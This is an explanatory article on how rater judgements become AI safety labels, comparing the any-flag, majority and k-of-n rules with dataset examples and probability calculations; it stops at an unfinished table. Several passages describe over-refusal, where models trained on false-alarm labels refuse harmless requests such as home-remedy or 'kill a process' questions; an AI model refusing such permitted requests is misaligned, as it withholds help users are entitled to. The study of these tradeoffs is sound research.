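# Labelling content unsafe when any rater flags it: how the rule works, whom it favours and what it costs

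## How raters' judgements become a safety label

Safety labelling means sorting items (prompts, chatbot answers, conversations or images) into safe and unsafe so that AI developers can train and test their systems on them. People do much of this sorting, usually several per item, and language models increasingly work alongside or replace them. Raters often disagree, but most training and testing methods need one label per item, so developers need an aggregation rule to combine several judgements into one. Developers usually go with the majority. Some instead use the any-flag rule, which labels an item unsafe if even one rater objects.

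*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot answer that suggests tea for a cough. The answer comes from DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that large panels of people rated for safety. It could pass for medical advice, and some raters called it unsafe while others saw no harm. The panel of five raters that judges the tea answer below is invented, but real projects use the same steps.

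### From guidelines to flags

Before raters can judge content, someone has to define "unsafe". *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes this stage in detail for a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations. Its twelve raters worked from a policy that defined each category of hazard, with rules for what falls inside and outside it and a long list of examples. Raters had to judge by context and not word by word, pick the fewest categories that fit, choose "Safe" if none did, and choose "Needs Caution" if they could not tell. At least three raters judged each item, without looking at one another's answers.

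The core list of hazards (violence, weapons, self-harm and so on) does not cover home remedies, but a rater who disliked the tea answer could have ticked "Other" and picked or typed a reason. The NVIDIA team later sorted those reasons into nine further categories, including "Unauthorized Advice". If a rater ticks any hazard category, that counts as a judgement of "unsafe", and one such judgement from one rater is a flag.

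A "Needs Caution" rating can be counted as either safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues counted it as safe in all the experiments they report, which yields a permissive model, and they point out that counting it as unsafe would yield a defensive one. This choice can change the number of flags on the tea answer before any votes are counted.

Most panels are small. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, reviewed eleven English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and nearly all had three to five raters per item. The largest exception had up to 641 raters per item, but for only fifteen examples.

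### From flags to one label

Suppose five raters judge the tea answer and two of them flag it.

The majority rule labels an item unsafe if more than half of its raters flag it. Only two of five raters flagged the tea answer, so this rule labels it safe. Under the any-flag rule (some papers call it "any-vote" or "union"), one flag is enough, so the same answer is labelled unsafe. Both are cases of the k-of-n rule, which labels an item unsafe if at least *k* of its *n* raters flag it. The developer chooses *k*. Setting *k* to 1 gives the any-flag rule, and with five raters, setting it to 3 gives the majority rule.

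| Rule, with five raters | Flags needed for "unsafe" | Label when two raters flag |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 1 | Unsafe |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | Unsafe |
| Majority | 3 | Safe |
| Unanimous | 5 | Safe |

Under the any-flag rule, an item counts as safe only if all raters agree that it is. If all five raters flag an item, or none does, every rule in the table gives it the same label. The rules differ only on items that split the raters, so how much the choice of rule matters depends on how often raters disagree.

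Some labelling rules require more than a majority. *LionGuard* (2024) reports a moderation classifier trained on labels from three language models. Its developers compared a 2-of-3 threshold with a 3-of-3 threshold and chose the latter because it gave more accurate labels. This reverses the any-flag rule, since a single "safe" judgement is enough to keep an item from being labelled unsafe.

Majority voting appears to be the usual way to combine raters' labels. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 papers, up to 2022, that introduced text datasets of all kinds. Where several labels needed combining, 34% of the papers reported a majority vote, 14% had a skilled annotator decide each case, and 46% did not make the method clear. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Mah and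 colleagues (2026) also call majority voting standard practice, and object that it silences minorities among the raters.

Some projects use discussion or a second review before a vote, or instead of one. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), eight raters discussed their disagreements with the researchers and tightened the definitions before settling the labels by majority. A language model then labelled the full dataset of 56,931 sentences, using those human labels as examples. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two of five human raters and a language model label each item. If their labels differ, a sixth person and a second language model each propose a label. The three raters who have not yet judged the item then vote between the proposals without knowing who wrote which. Under this process, a single flag on the tea answer would have led to a second review rather than an unsafe label.

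Verdicts also have to be combined when all the raters are machines. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combines three guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts or answers and block those they judge unsafe. One has three possible verdicts and the others have two each, which makes twelve combinations, and the three models often disagree. The researchers sorted the combinations into five levels from "safe core" to "unsafe core", with only unanimous verdicts at the two ends. These levels record disagreement that a vote would discard.

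The any-flag rule labels an item unsafe when any one of several raters flags it. AEGIS2.0 used "any" in two other ways that are easy to confuse with this rule. Each human rater flagged an item by ticking any hazard category, but a majority vote across raters decided whether the item was unsafe. When that majority found a conversation unsafe, three language models judged the chatbot's answer separately, because the user's messages might have been the only unsafe part. A majority of the models decided whether the answer was safe, but its list of hazards included every hazard that any of them named. Evidence about how one rater's hazard categories are combined, or about multiple automated judges, does not automatically apply to the any-flag rule.

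### What developers do with the label

According to Oesterling and colleagues, such labels end up in training data, in the reward signals that steer a model during training, and in evaluations. The consequences for the tea answer are rather different in each.

A developer may train a guard model on the labelled data, as NVIDIA did with AEGIS2.0, using the majority labels. The resulting classifier returns separate verdicts on the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer, along with the hazard categories it detects. One mislabelled home remedy among thousands of items will hardly matter, but if the raters' judgements and the rule repeatedly produce unsafe labels for home remedies, the guard model will learn to block them. A developer may also train the chatbot itself on the labels, rewarding it for safe answers and for refusing when no safe answer is possible. Someone who asks about a home remedy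 for a cough then gets a refusal directly from the chatbot.

Safety labels can also go into a score. A safety benchmark gives a model many prompts and counts the unsafe answers, usually with an automated judge, which is checked against human labels. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports one such check. The judge, Meta's guard model Llama Guard, flagged 27,045 of 560,170 answers as unsafe. Three trained raters labelled a sample, and the majority decided each label. Of the 660 sampled answers that Llama Guard had flagged, the majority agreed on 358 and rejected 302, or 46%.

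That 46% depends on the aggregation rule as well as on Llama Guard. Under an any-flag rule, every rejected answer that even one of the three raters had flagged would have counted as unsafe, and Llama Guard would have looked better. The 302 could only have fallen, though the published totals do not show by how much.

### Missed harms, false alarms and over-refusal

A label can be wrong in two ways. A missed harm is an unsafe item labelled "safe", and a false alarm is a safe item labelled "unsafe". Suppose the cough was a sign of pneumonia and a careful answer would have mentioned a doctor. With two flags out of five, the majority rule gives the label "safe", which is a missed harm. If the user had an ordinary cold, the "unsafe" label from the any-flag rule is a false alarm.

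Lowering the number of flags needed to label an item unsafe can only move items from safe to unsafe, so it never increases missed harms or reduces false alarms. How good this tradeoff is depends on how many raters there are, how often they catch real harms and how often they flag harmless items.

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request. A typical trigger is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because it shares the word "kill" with requests that a model should refuse. False alarms are errors in the training labels. They can cause over-refusal, but a model can also over-refuse for other reasons.

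Researchers measure over-refusal with test sets such as XSTest, whose 450 prompts mix unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. This measurement also depends on raters. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the researchers independently marked whether each response to XSTest was a refusal. Any two of them agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3% of responses, even though identifying a refusal is simpler than judging whether an answer is safe.

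### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

A label can only be a missed harm or a false alarm if the item has a correct label. Whether it has one depends on what the developer asked the raters to do, and Röttger and colleagues draw a distinction here that is important for the any-flag rule.

In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a policy that somebody else has written, regardless of their own views. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content rules needs labels of this kind. When raters disagree, either a rater misapplied the policy or the policy was unclear or had a gap. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own views, as they would in an opinion survey, and their disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to collect. Some disagreement may still come from mistakes, but without a policy to check against, a mistake is hard to tell from a minority opinion.

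Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of twenty raters. The descriptive group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and given detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no guidelines.

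| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Raters in the control group were asked to be objective and given an official-sounding question and a definition, but they agreed no better than people reporting their personal feelings. Raters needed the detailed guidelines to reach agreement.

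These figures also give a rough idea of how often the aggregation rule would matter, since the any-flag rule and some stricter rule give different labels whenever a panel splits. Five raters form ten pairs, of which four disagree if there is one dissenter and six if the raters split two against three. In the descriptive group about 26% of pairs disagreed, so panels of five from that group would split on somewhere between 43% and 65% of the posts. For the prescriptive group the range is 10% to 16%. Ordinary material would probably split raters less often, since Röttger and colleagues deliberately picked posts on which earlier raters had disagreed, but the gap between the groups is still large.

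If only one of the five raters flags the tea answer under a prescriptive policy, someone can check that flag against the guidelines. If the guidelines forbid medical suggestions of any kind, the lone rater is right and the other four have missed a violation. If they permit common home remedies, the lone rater is wrong. If they don't mention the matter, the policy needs another line. Counting the raters on each side can't settle which of these is true. Anyone who uses the any-flag rule here is betting that lone flaggers tend to notice what others overlook, or at least that a missed violation is worse than a false alarm.

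In descriptive annotation, a single flag from a panel of five means that one rater finds the answer unsafe, and it is an error only if that rater misread the task. The any-flag rule is therefore a decision to let any one rater's objection settle the label, while the majority rule is a decision to require objections from more than half. Röttger and colleagues argue that reducing descriptive judgements to one label, by majority or any other method, defeats the purpose of collecting them. A developer who needs a filter has to do it anyway, but should not treat the resulting label as a finding about what is harmful.

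The two kinds of annotation are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Someone has to decide what the policy says about home remedies, and as Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between people's values. Prescriptive annotation moves that choice from the raters to the policy's author. Many datasets mix the two kinds, which Röttger and colleagues consider the worst option because the labels neither represent the range of opinion properly nor reflect one standard consistently. AEGIS2.0 is heavily prescriptive, with definitions, audits and training sessions, but its raters are also told to notice whether a text makes them uncomfortable. A flag may therefore come from the policy or from a rater's discomfort, and the label doesn't record which.

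## Where any-flag rules are used

"Any" rules are common in safety labelling, usually to combine one rater's answers to several questions. Some evaluations also use them to combine the verdicts of automated judges. Datasets that label an item unsafe because one of several people flagged it are much harder to find.

### One rater and several questions

The conversations in DICES come from sessions in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. As Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, explain, each rater of the smaller of its two sets answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of content policy, and the possible answers are "No", "Yes" and "Unsure". A formula then turns one rater's answers into that rater's overall verdict:

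- unsafe, if the rater answered "Yes" to at least one question
- unsure, if the rater never answered "Yes" but answered "Unsure" at least once
- safe, if the rater answered "No" to everything

This is the same as ranking the answers "No", "Unsure" and "Yes" from lowest to highest and taking the highest one given. Someone who thinks the tea answer could harm a sick person, but sees nothing else wrong with it, answers "Yes" once and "No" fifteen times, so the verdict is unsafe. The researchers also apply the formula separately to the questions on harm, bias and policy, so each topic gets its own rating.

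The formula combines a single rater's answers and does not let one rater overrule the others. If one of the 104 raters calls a conversation unsafe, the other 103 verdicts do not change, and the dataset stores all 104. Aroyo and colleagues took the majority vote when they needed a single crowd verdict to compare with the expert label, which comes from trust-and-safety specialists. A conversation can therefore receive dozens of "Yes" answers and still count as safe in that vote.

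The formula affects the number of flags because every extra question is another chance to answer "Yes". Suppose a rater wrongly answers "Yes" to 2% of questions about harmless conversations, and the errors are independent. With 16 questions, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. With the 24 questions of the larger DICES set, it is about 38%. Real errors are probably not independent, since a rater who misreads a joke as a threat may answer several questions wrongly at once, which lowers the chance. Still, two datasets with equally careful raters can have different numbers of flags because one has a longer questionnaire.

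BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), has a similar rule. Raters checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm. A pair counts as safe only if the rater finds it "risk-neutral" in all 14, meaning that it neither creates nor promotes any of those harms. Raters judge the question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a good answer can still count as safe. The categories overlap (the ratings for hate speech and for discrimination have a correlation of 0.408), which is another reason not to treat the 14 judgements as independent.

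A single risky category also affects how answers are ranked later in the BeaverTails process. Raters rank several answers to the same question by harmlessness, and the instructions require them to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. An answer with one mild problem therefore ranks below every answer with none.

Software can apply the same logic without raters. OpenAI's moderation tool, as Ji and colleagues describe it, flags a text if its score in any of seven harm categories passes a set threshold.

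"Any" is so common at this step because a safety policy is normally a list of things a reply must not do, and a reply that does one of them breaks the policy. A reply with bomb-making instructions is unsafe even if it contains no hate speech, privacy violation or medical misinformation. The meaning of "unsafe" therefore justifies the rule for combining answers to different questions, but not for combining different raters' answers to the same question.

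### Several automated judges

The clearest current example of an any-flag rule across judges is *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a Korean benchmark that tests twelve models that take both images and text on 14,135 items. One subset, KSAFE-MM-G, adapts widely shared risks to a Korean setting. The other, KSAFE-MM-C, starts from Korean social issues and history, and most of its prompts use one of ten jailbreak strategies (ways to disguise a harmful request). Two language models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, judge each response, and the attack counts as successful if either one classifies the response as harmful.

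Kim and colleagues chose this rule because the two judges miss different things. In one of their examples, a model listed techniques for manipulating public opinion. GPT-5 nano labelled the response unsafe because it gave usable methods, while Qwen3-235B labelled it safe as an educational explanation. In another, a model wrote a comment mocking delivery workers who were protesting over safety. GPT-5 nano labelled it safe because it gave no usable instructions, while Qwen3-235B labelled it unsafe because it was demeaning. A developer who thinks both responses are harmful needs to use both judges and treat a flag from either as enough.

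The researchers also rescored all twelve models under other rules. The attack success rate below is the share of responses that count as harmful, averaged over the models.

| Rule | KSAFE-MM-C | KSAFE-MM-G |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano alone | 21.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Either judge | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Both judges | 13.8% | 19.2% |

About twice as many responses count as successful attacks under "either" as under "both". The difference, 17.1 percentage points on KSAFE-MM-C and 18.7 on KSAFE-MM-G, is the share of responses that only one judge flagged. On KSAFE-MM-G, GPT-5 nano alone flagged 13.9 points of that share and Qwen3-235B alone flagged 4.8, so the "either" score there is only 4.8 points higher than GPT-5 nano's own score.

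The published human check does not establish whether the lone flags are right. On 300 responses, the automated verdict matched human annotators 81.3% of the time overall, but the rate could be much lower on responses where the judges disagreed.

The choice of rule affected the ranking of models less than it affected the percentages. The most and least vulnerable models on each subset were the same under all four rules, but some models in between changed places. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.69 and 0.99 when the "either" ranking was compared with the others. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the rule changes only the scale and not the ordering is therefore a little too strong. Someone who wants to know which model is worst can largely ignore the rule, but someone choosing between two models in the middle of the table can't. A percentage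 from this benchmark is also hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

Three of the twelve models belong to the same family as one of the judges, so that judge might be too lenient with them. Scoring those three with only the unrelated judge changed their rankings by at most two places. The "either" rule also gives some protection against this bias, because a response flagged by one judge is labelled unsafe even if the other judge passes it.

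In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) use "any-vote" to mean nearly the opposite of a rule that lets one judge make a response unsafe. They work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and which often become less safe when retrained for a special task. Their remedy is a small add-on to the model's weights, derived from an original model that still refuses harmful requests. To measure whether it helped, they had three language models judge each response and compared five ways of turning the verdicts into a label.

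The "optimistic any-vote" favours the model under test by giving a response the *desirable* label if any one of the three judges chooses it. On a harmful prompt the desirable label is "refusal", so a response counts as harmful compliance only if no judge sees a refusal. Under the k-of-n rule, this is a 3-of-3 threshold for "unsafe", the highest possible with three judges. On a harmless prompt the desirable label is that the model accepted the request, so one judge choosing it is enough to rule out over-refusal.

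Han and Takahashi rejected this rule and used the majority vote instead. The table shows the average percentage-point improvement in the safety score after adding the patch, for retrained versions of four base models.

| Base model | Majority | Optimistic any-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +26.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +2.1 |

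The any-vote makes the patch look three to seven times as effective on the two small models, but less effective on the two larger ones. Han and Takahashi mention ceilings as a problem with the any-vote, which may explain the result on the larger models. If one favourable verdict is enough, many responses already count as safe before the patch, which leaves little room for improvement. Han and Takahashi had good reason to distrust a rule that can make their own method look better, but their result is not evidence against the any-flag rule because they did not compare the majority with a harm veto, in which one "unsafe" verdict decides.

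The extent of the judges' disagreement does carry over. All three gave the same label to only 22.4% of about 276,000 responses. Changing the judge could also reverse the result. For the retrained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, safety improved by 2.0 points according to one judge alone and fell by 22.0 according to another. When judges differ this much, a rule that lets any one of them decide mostly records the verdicts of whichever judge uses the deciding label most readily. This applies to a harm veto as much as to an optimistic any-vote.

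### Several human raters

The any-flag rule appears to be rare with human panels. The large safety datasets mostly use some form of majority vote. Some analyses do apply the any-flag rule, such as the any-vote analysis of EquityMedQA, a collection of medical questions for testing language models for bias.

LaMDA, the Google chatbot project that produced the conversations for DICES, used a rule that combined answers across raters and questions. Three crowdworkers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each reply violated each of several safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if at least two of the three answered "no" on every objective. "Maybe" counted against a reply just as "yes" did, but one rater alone could not get it labelled unsafe.

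The LaMDA rule takes the majority first, within each objective, and then applies "any" across the objectives. Doing it the other way round can change the label. Suppose three raters judge a reply against two objectives:

| Rater | Causes harm? | Shows unfair bias? | This rater's overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Unsafe |
| B | No | Yes | Unsafe |
| C | No | No | Safe |

Each objective has two "no" answers, so the reply is safe under the LaMDA rule. If a developer instead works out each rater's verdict with the DICES formula and then takes the majority, the reply is unsafe, because two of the three verdicts are. Both procedures use a majority and treat one violation as enough, yet they give different labels to a reply that most of the raters objected to. Under the any-flag rule, the order of the steps makes no difference, because one "yes" from any rater on any objective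 makes the reply unsafe.

Google used these scores to train LaMDA to predict the safety of its own candidate replies, and the system dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. An any-flag rule would have labelled more of the training examples unsafe, and the filter would probably have dropped more replies.

AEGIS2.0 also relies on the majority, but it applies a different kind of "any" rule to prompts. Raters judged each conversation as a whole, and Ghosh and colleagues gave the prompt the same label as the conversation. They reasoned that a prompt should count as unsafe if it was unsafe itself or was of a type that draws out harmful answers. A prompt can thus be labelled unsafe because of the answer that followed it. This rule applies to the parts of a conversation, and a single rater's flag is still not enough to make the label unsafe.

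MLCommons used majority labels from three raters to estimate how often Llama Guard was wrong. A majority label prevents one careless rater from making a correct verdict look like an error. But if two of the three raters overlook a harm that Llama Guard caught, the check counts that correct verdict as a false alarm.

It is less clear whether BeaverTails uses an any-flag rule. Its first release, of 30,207 pairs, had one rater per pair, so the any-flag and majority rules give the same labels, and one person ticking one category was enough to label a pair unsafe. The second release has 99,734 unique pairs with an average of 3.34 ratings each. Multiplying these gives roughly the 333,963 labelled entries that Ji and colleagues report, which suggests that the dataset lists each rater's label as a separate entry. If so, a pair can appear once as safe and once as unsafe, and anyone training a model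 on the data has to choose an aggregation rule or train on contradictory labels.

That choice would affect a fair number of pairs. The raters agreed on safe versus unsafe 81.68% of the time, so they disagreed about 18% of the time. When a panel of three splits, two of its three pairings of raters disagree, so the share of panels that split is 1.5 times the disagreement rate, or about 27%. For AEGIS2.0, where agreement was about 74%, the same arithmetic gives about 39%, assuming the 74% figure measures the same kind of agreement.

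### Why a developer might choose either rule

The argument for an any-flag rule is strongest when raters or judges miss different kinds of harm, as the two judges in KSAFE-MM seem to. A majority rule then discards correct flags, because a harm that only one judge can recognise never gets a second vote. The argument is also stronger when false alarms do little damage. In a benchmark, a false alarm makes a model look somewhat worse than it is, and the developer can have a person read the disputed responses before acting on the score. Reporting the "either" and "both" figures side by side, as Kim and colleagues do, requires no extra judging and shows how much of the score depends on flags from only one judge.

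The majority rule makes more sense when raters are interchangeable and the main worry is carelessness. If five people with the same training apply the same policy, a lone flag is more likely to be a mistake than it would be if one of them were a specialist. False alarms also do more harm in training data, where no one rechecks each label.

An any-flag rule can also undo other choices in a dataset's design. Ghosh and colleagues gave their raters a "Needs Caution" option so that uncertain content would not automatically be labelled unsafe. Suppose two raters choose that option for the tea answer and a third ticks a hazard category. If the developer counts "Needs Caution" as safe, the majority rule keeps the answer out of the unsafe class. An any-flag rule labels it unsafe because of the third rater's flag, so the "Needs Caution" option has no effect on that item's label.

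| Dataset or study | What the rule combines | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | One rater's answers to 16 or 24 questions | Any "Yes" makes that rater's verdict unsafe |
| BeaverTails | One rater's judgements on 14 harm categories | Any risky category makes the pair unsafe |
| KSAFE-MM | Two automated judges | Either judge can make a response harmful |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Three automated judges | Majority, after rejecting an any-vote for the desirable label |
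| LaMDA | Three human raters on each safety objective | Safe if two of three answer "no" on every objective |
| AEGIS2.0 | At least three human raters | Majority |
| MLCommons v0.5 | Three human raters | Majority |

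## How the threshold and the number of raters set the label

How often an aggregation rule errs depends partly on how often a rater flags items that are actually unsafe (the detection rate) and how often a rater flags safe ones (the false-flag rate). These definitions apply to prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the same formulas give only the chance that somebody objects.

### Independent raters

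Suppose that each rater flags an item with probability *p*, and that one rater's judgement carries no information about another's. A single rater stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* raters stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The any-flag rule labels the item unsafe in every other case, which has probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table covers a safe item that each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging and an unsafe item whose harm only 30% of raters notice. Its last row uses 104 raters, the size of the panel in the smaller DICES set.

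| Raters | Any-flag rule labels the safe item unsafe | Any-flag rule catches the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 99.9% |
| 104 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Although each rater in the table passes 95% of safe items, a panel of 14 or more raters is more likely than not to label a safe item unsafe.

For a higher threshold, the calculation has to add up every way of reaching it. There are C(*n*, *j*) ways to choose which *j* of the *n* raters flag the item, and each has probability *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The *k*-of-*n* rule therefore labels the item unsafe with probability

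Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

With five raters and the same two items, the thresholds compare as follows.

| Rule | Labels the safe item unsafe | Catches the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 47.2% |
| Majority | 0.1% | 16.3% |
| Unanimous | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

Requiring two flags instead of one removes nine tenths of the false alarms and a little under half of the detections. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

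The majority's 16% seems to conflict with the usual argument for majority voting, which rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem holds that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. When only 30% of raters notice a harm, the second condition fails, because each rater is more likely to be wrong about that item. Adding raters then makes the majority less accurate. It catches the harm 21.6% of the time with three raters, 16.3% with five and 7.8% with eleven. This is the best mathematical argument for the any-flag rule, but it applies only to harms that most raters miss.

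### Panels of different sizes

The any-flag rule becomes stricter as the panel grows, even if the guidelines and the pool of raters stay the same. An item that 10% of raters would flag has a 27% chance of being labelled unsafe by a panel of three and a 41% chance with a panel of five. Any-flag labels from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A model may look safer on one dataset than on another only because fewer raters labelled each item.

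The number of ratings per item can also vary within a single dataset, as in AEGIS2.0 and the second release of BeaverTails. An any-flag rule would then set a stricter standard for items with more ratings. If a project sends its doubtful items to extra raters, those items face the strictest standard.

Adding raters makes an any-flag label stricter and also changes what it measures. Suppose only one person in a pool of twenty raters would flag the tea answer. A panel of three drawn at random includes that person 15% of the time, a panel of five 25% of the time, and the whole pool always does. As the panel grows, an any-flag label comes closer to recording whether anyone in the pool objects. A majority label estimates whether most of the pool objects, and adding raters makes that estimate more precise.

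Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled committees that accept a project if at least *k* of *n* members approve it. In their "polyarchy", one member's approval is enough to accept a project, just as one rater's flag is enough to label an item unsafe under the any-flag rule. They proved that if *k* stays fixed, a larger committee accepts more projects, both good and bad. To offset this, *k* has to rise with *n*, though by less than *n* does.

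Raising the threshold helps a lot with 104 raters, because a large panel provides far more information than a small one and the any-flag rule discards most of it. If the developer requires eight flags instead of one, the 104 raters label a safe item unsafe 15.0% of the time, close to the 14.3% for three raters under the any-flag rule. The larger panel then catches the hard-to-see harm practically always, while the three raters catch it only 65.7% of the time.

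One practical advantage of the polyarchy is that rating can stop as soon as one rater flags an item. By the formula in Sah and Stiglitz, a project with up to five raters would need an average of [1 − (1 − *p*)⁵]/*p* judgements per item, or 2.8 for the harm that 30% notice and 4.5 for the safe item. Most items in ordinary traffic are safe, so the saving is usually small. Stopping early also leaves the developer without the full count of flags needed to apply another threshold later.

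### Raters who share views

Real raters are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns against inferring that voters are independent merely because they do not influence one another. People who never meet may still share evidence, concepts or distractions, and these common causes make their errors coincide. Annotators of one dataset typically read the same guidelines and the same ambiguous sentence.

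Suppose that 20% of safe items are touchy, like the tea answer, and that each rater flags a touchy item with probability 25%. Nobody flags the other 80% of safe items. The average false-flag rate is still 5%, but with n raters the any-flag rule labels a safe item unsafe with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ).

| Raters | Independent flags | Flags concentrated on touchy items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 11.6% |
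| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% |
| 104 | 99.5% | 20.0% |

Growth slows because extra raters mostly flag items that somebody has already flagged, and it stops at 20% because there are no more touchy items to find. The exact figures depend on the invented 20% and 25%. But for any panel of two or more, if the share of raters who would flag an item varies between safe items, the average chance that no one flags a safe item is higher than the formula for independent raters gives.

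The more raters think alike, the fewer harms the any-flag rule catches, which is supposed to be its strength, and the less the choice of rule matters. Suppose 60% of raters notice half of the harms and nobody notices the other half, so that the average detection rate is again 30%. Five raters under the any-flag rule now catch 49% of harms instead of 83%, and no number of raters can catch more than 50%. The majority rule catches 34% of these harms instead of 16%, but its false alarms on the touchy items rise from 0.1% of all safe items to 2.1%.

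Votes from expert panels cluster in this way. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, analysed 700 videos of gallbladder operations. For each video, three experts from a pool of twenty judged whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy well enough to start clipping. About 30% of all votes were "yes". If the votes had been independent draws at that rate, 66% of the videos would have received at least one "yes", but only 48.6% did. Some of that clustering is appropriate, since experts should agree on clearly good or clearly bad videos. False alarms depend on the clustering among items with the same true status, which these totals can't isolate.

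*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive language models as judges of 1,000 Olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. Under one of the rules compared, a proof passes only if all three judges pass it, so a single objection fails it. This is an any-flag rule applied to bad proofs instead of unsafe items. Each judge's published precision and recall are enough to calculate the results this rule would have given if the judges' errors had been independent.

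| Rule | Good proofs it fails | Bad proofs it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection, as measured | 22% | 7% |
| Any objection, if judges were independent | 31% | 0.5% |
| Majority, as measured | 9% | 16% |

The any-objection rule raised fewer false alarms than it would have if the judges had erred independently, as the model with touchy items would suggest. But it passed about 45 bad proofs, where independent judges would have passed about three. These judges were checking mathematical proofs with a reference solution, which differs from judging safety. Still, multiplying individual error rates to estimate how often a panel will miss a harm could give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

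Researchers sometimes express such overlap as an effective number of judges. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, then *n* judges carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, so no threshold could have labelled those items correctly. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that compared pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

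These effective numbers describe how precise an average of the votes is. Putting 2.18 in place of *n* in the any-flag formula would give the wrong answer, because the chance of at least one flag depends on how the errors are distributed across items as well as on how strongly they correlate. A developer who has the individual votes can instead count how often at least one rater flagged an item that experts consider safe.

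### When one flag should be enough

Suppose a panel of *n* independent raters has returned exactly one flag. Let π be the share of all items that are unsafe, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-flag rate. Any one of the *n* raters could have been the one who flagged, so the chance that a random item is unsafe and receives exactly one flag is

π × *n* × *s* × (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹

and the chance that it is safe and receives exactly one flag is

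(1 − π) × *n* × *f* × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹

The label "safe" causes a missed harm in the first case, and the label "unsafe" causes a false alarm in the second. The developer minimises expected cost by multiplying each chance by the cost of its error and avoiding the larger product. The *n* cancels, and "unsafe" is the better label only if a missed harm costs more than

((1 − π)/π) × (*f*/*s*) × ((1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ⁻¹

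times as much as a false alarm.

The first factor is larger when unsafe items are rare, and the second is smaller when a flag is good evidence of harm. The last counts the raters who did not flag the item, and each decision not to flag is evidence that the item is safe.

If π = 0.1, *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, a rater doesn't flag 90% of safe items and 30% of unsafe ones. Each additional rater who doesn't flag an item therefore triples how much worse a missed harm must be than a false alarm to justify acting on a lone flag. It must be about 12 times as bad with three raters and about 104 times as bad with five. A developer who considers it fifty times as bad should act on a lone flag from a panel of three but ignore one from a panel of five.

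On the same figures, an item flagged by only one rater has an 8% chance of being unsafe if there are three raters, and about a 1% chance if there are five. Both are below the 10% chance before anyone rated the item, because the other raters' decisions not to flag it are stronger evidence than the one flag.

Repeating the calculation for other numbers of flags gives the best rule at every cost ratio.

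| A missed harm costs, in false alarms | Best rule with five raters |
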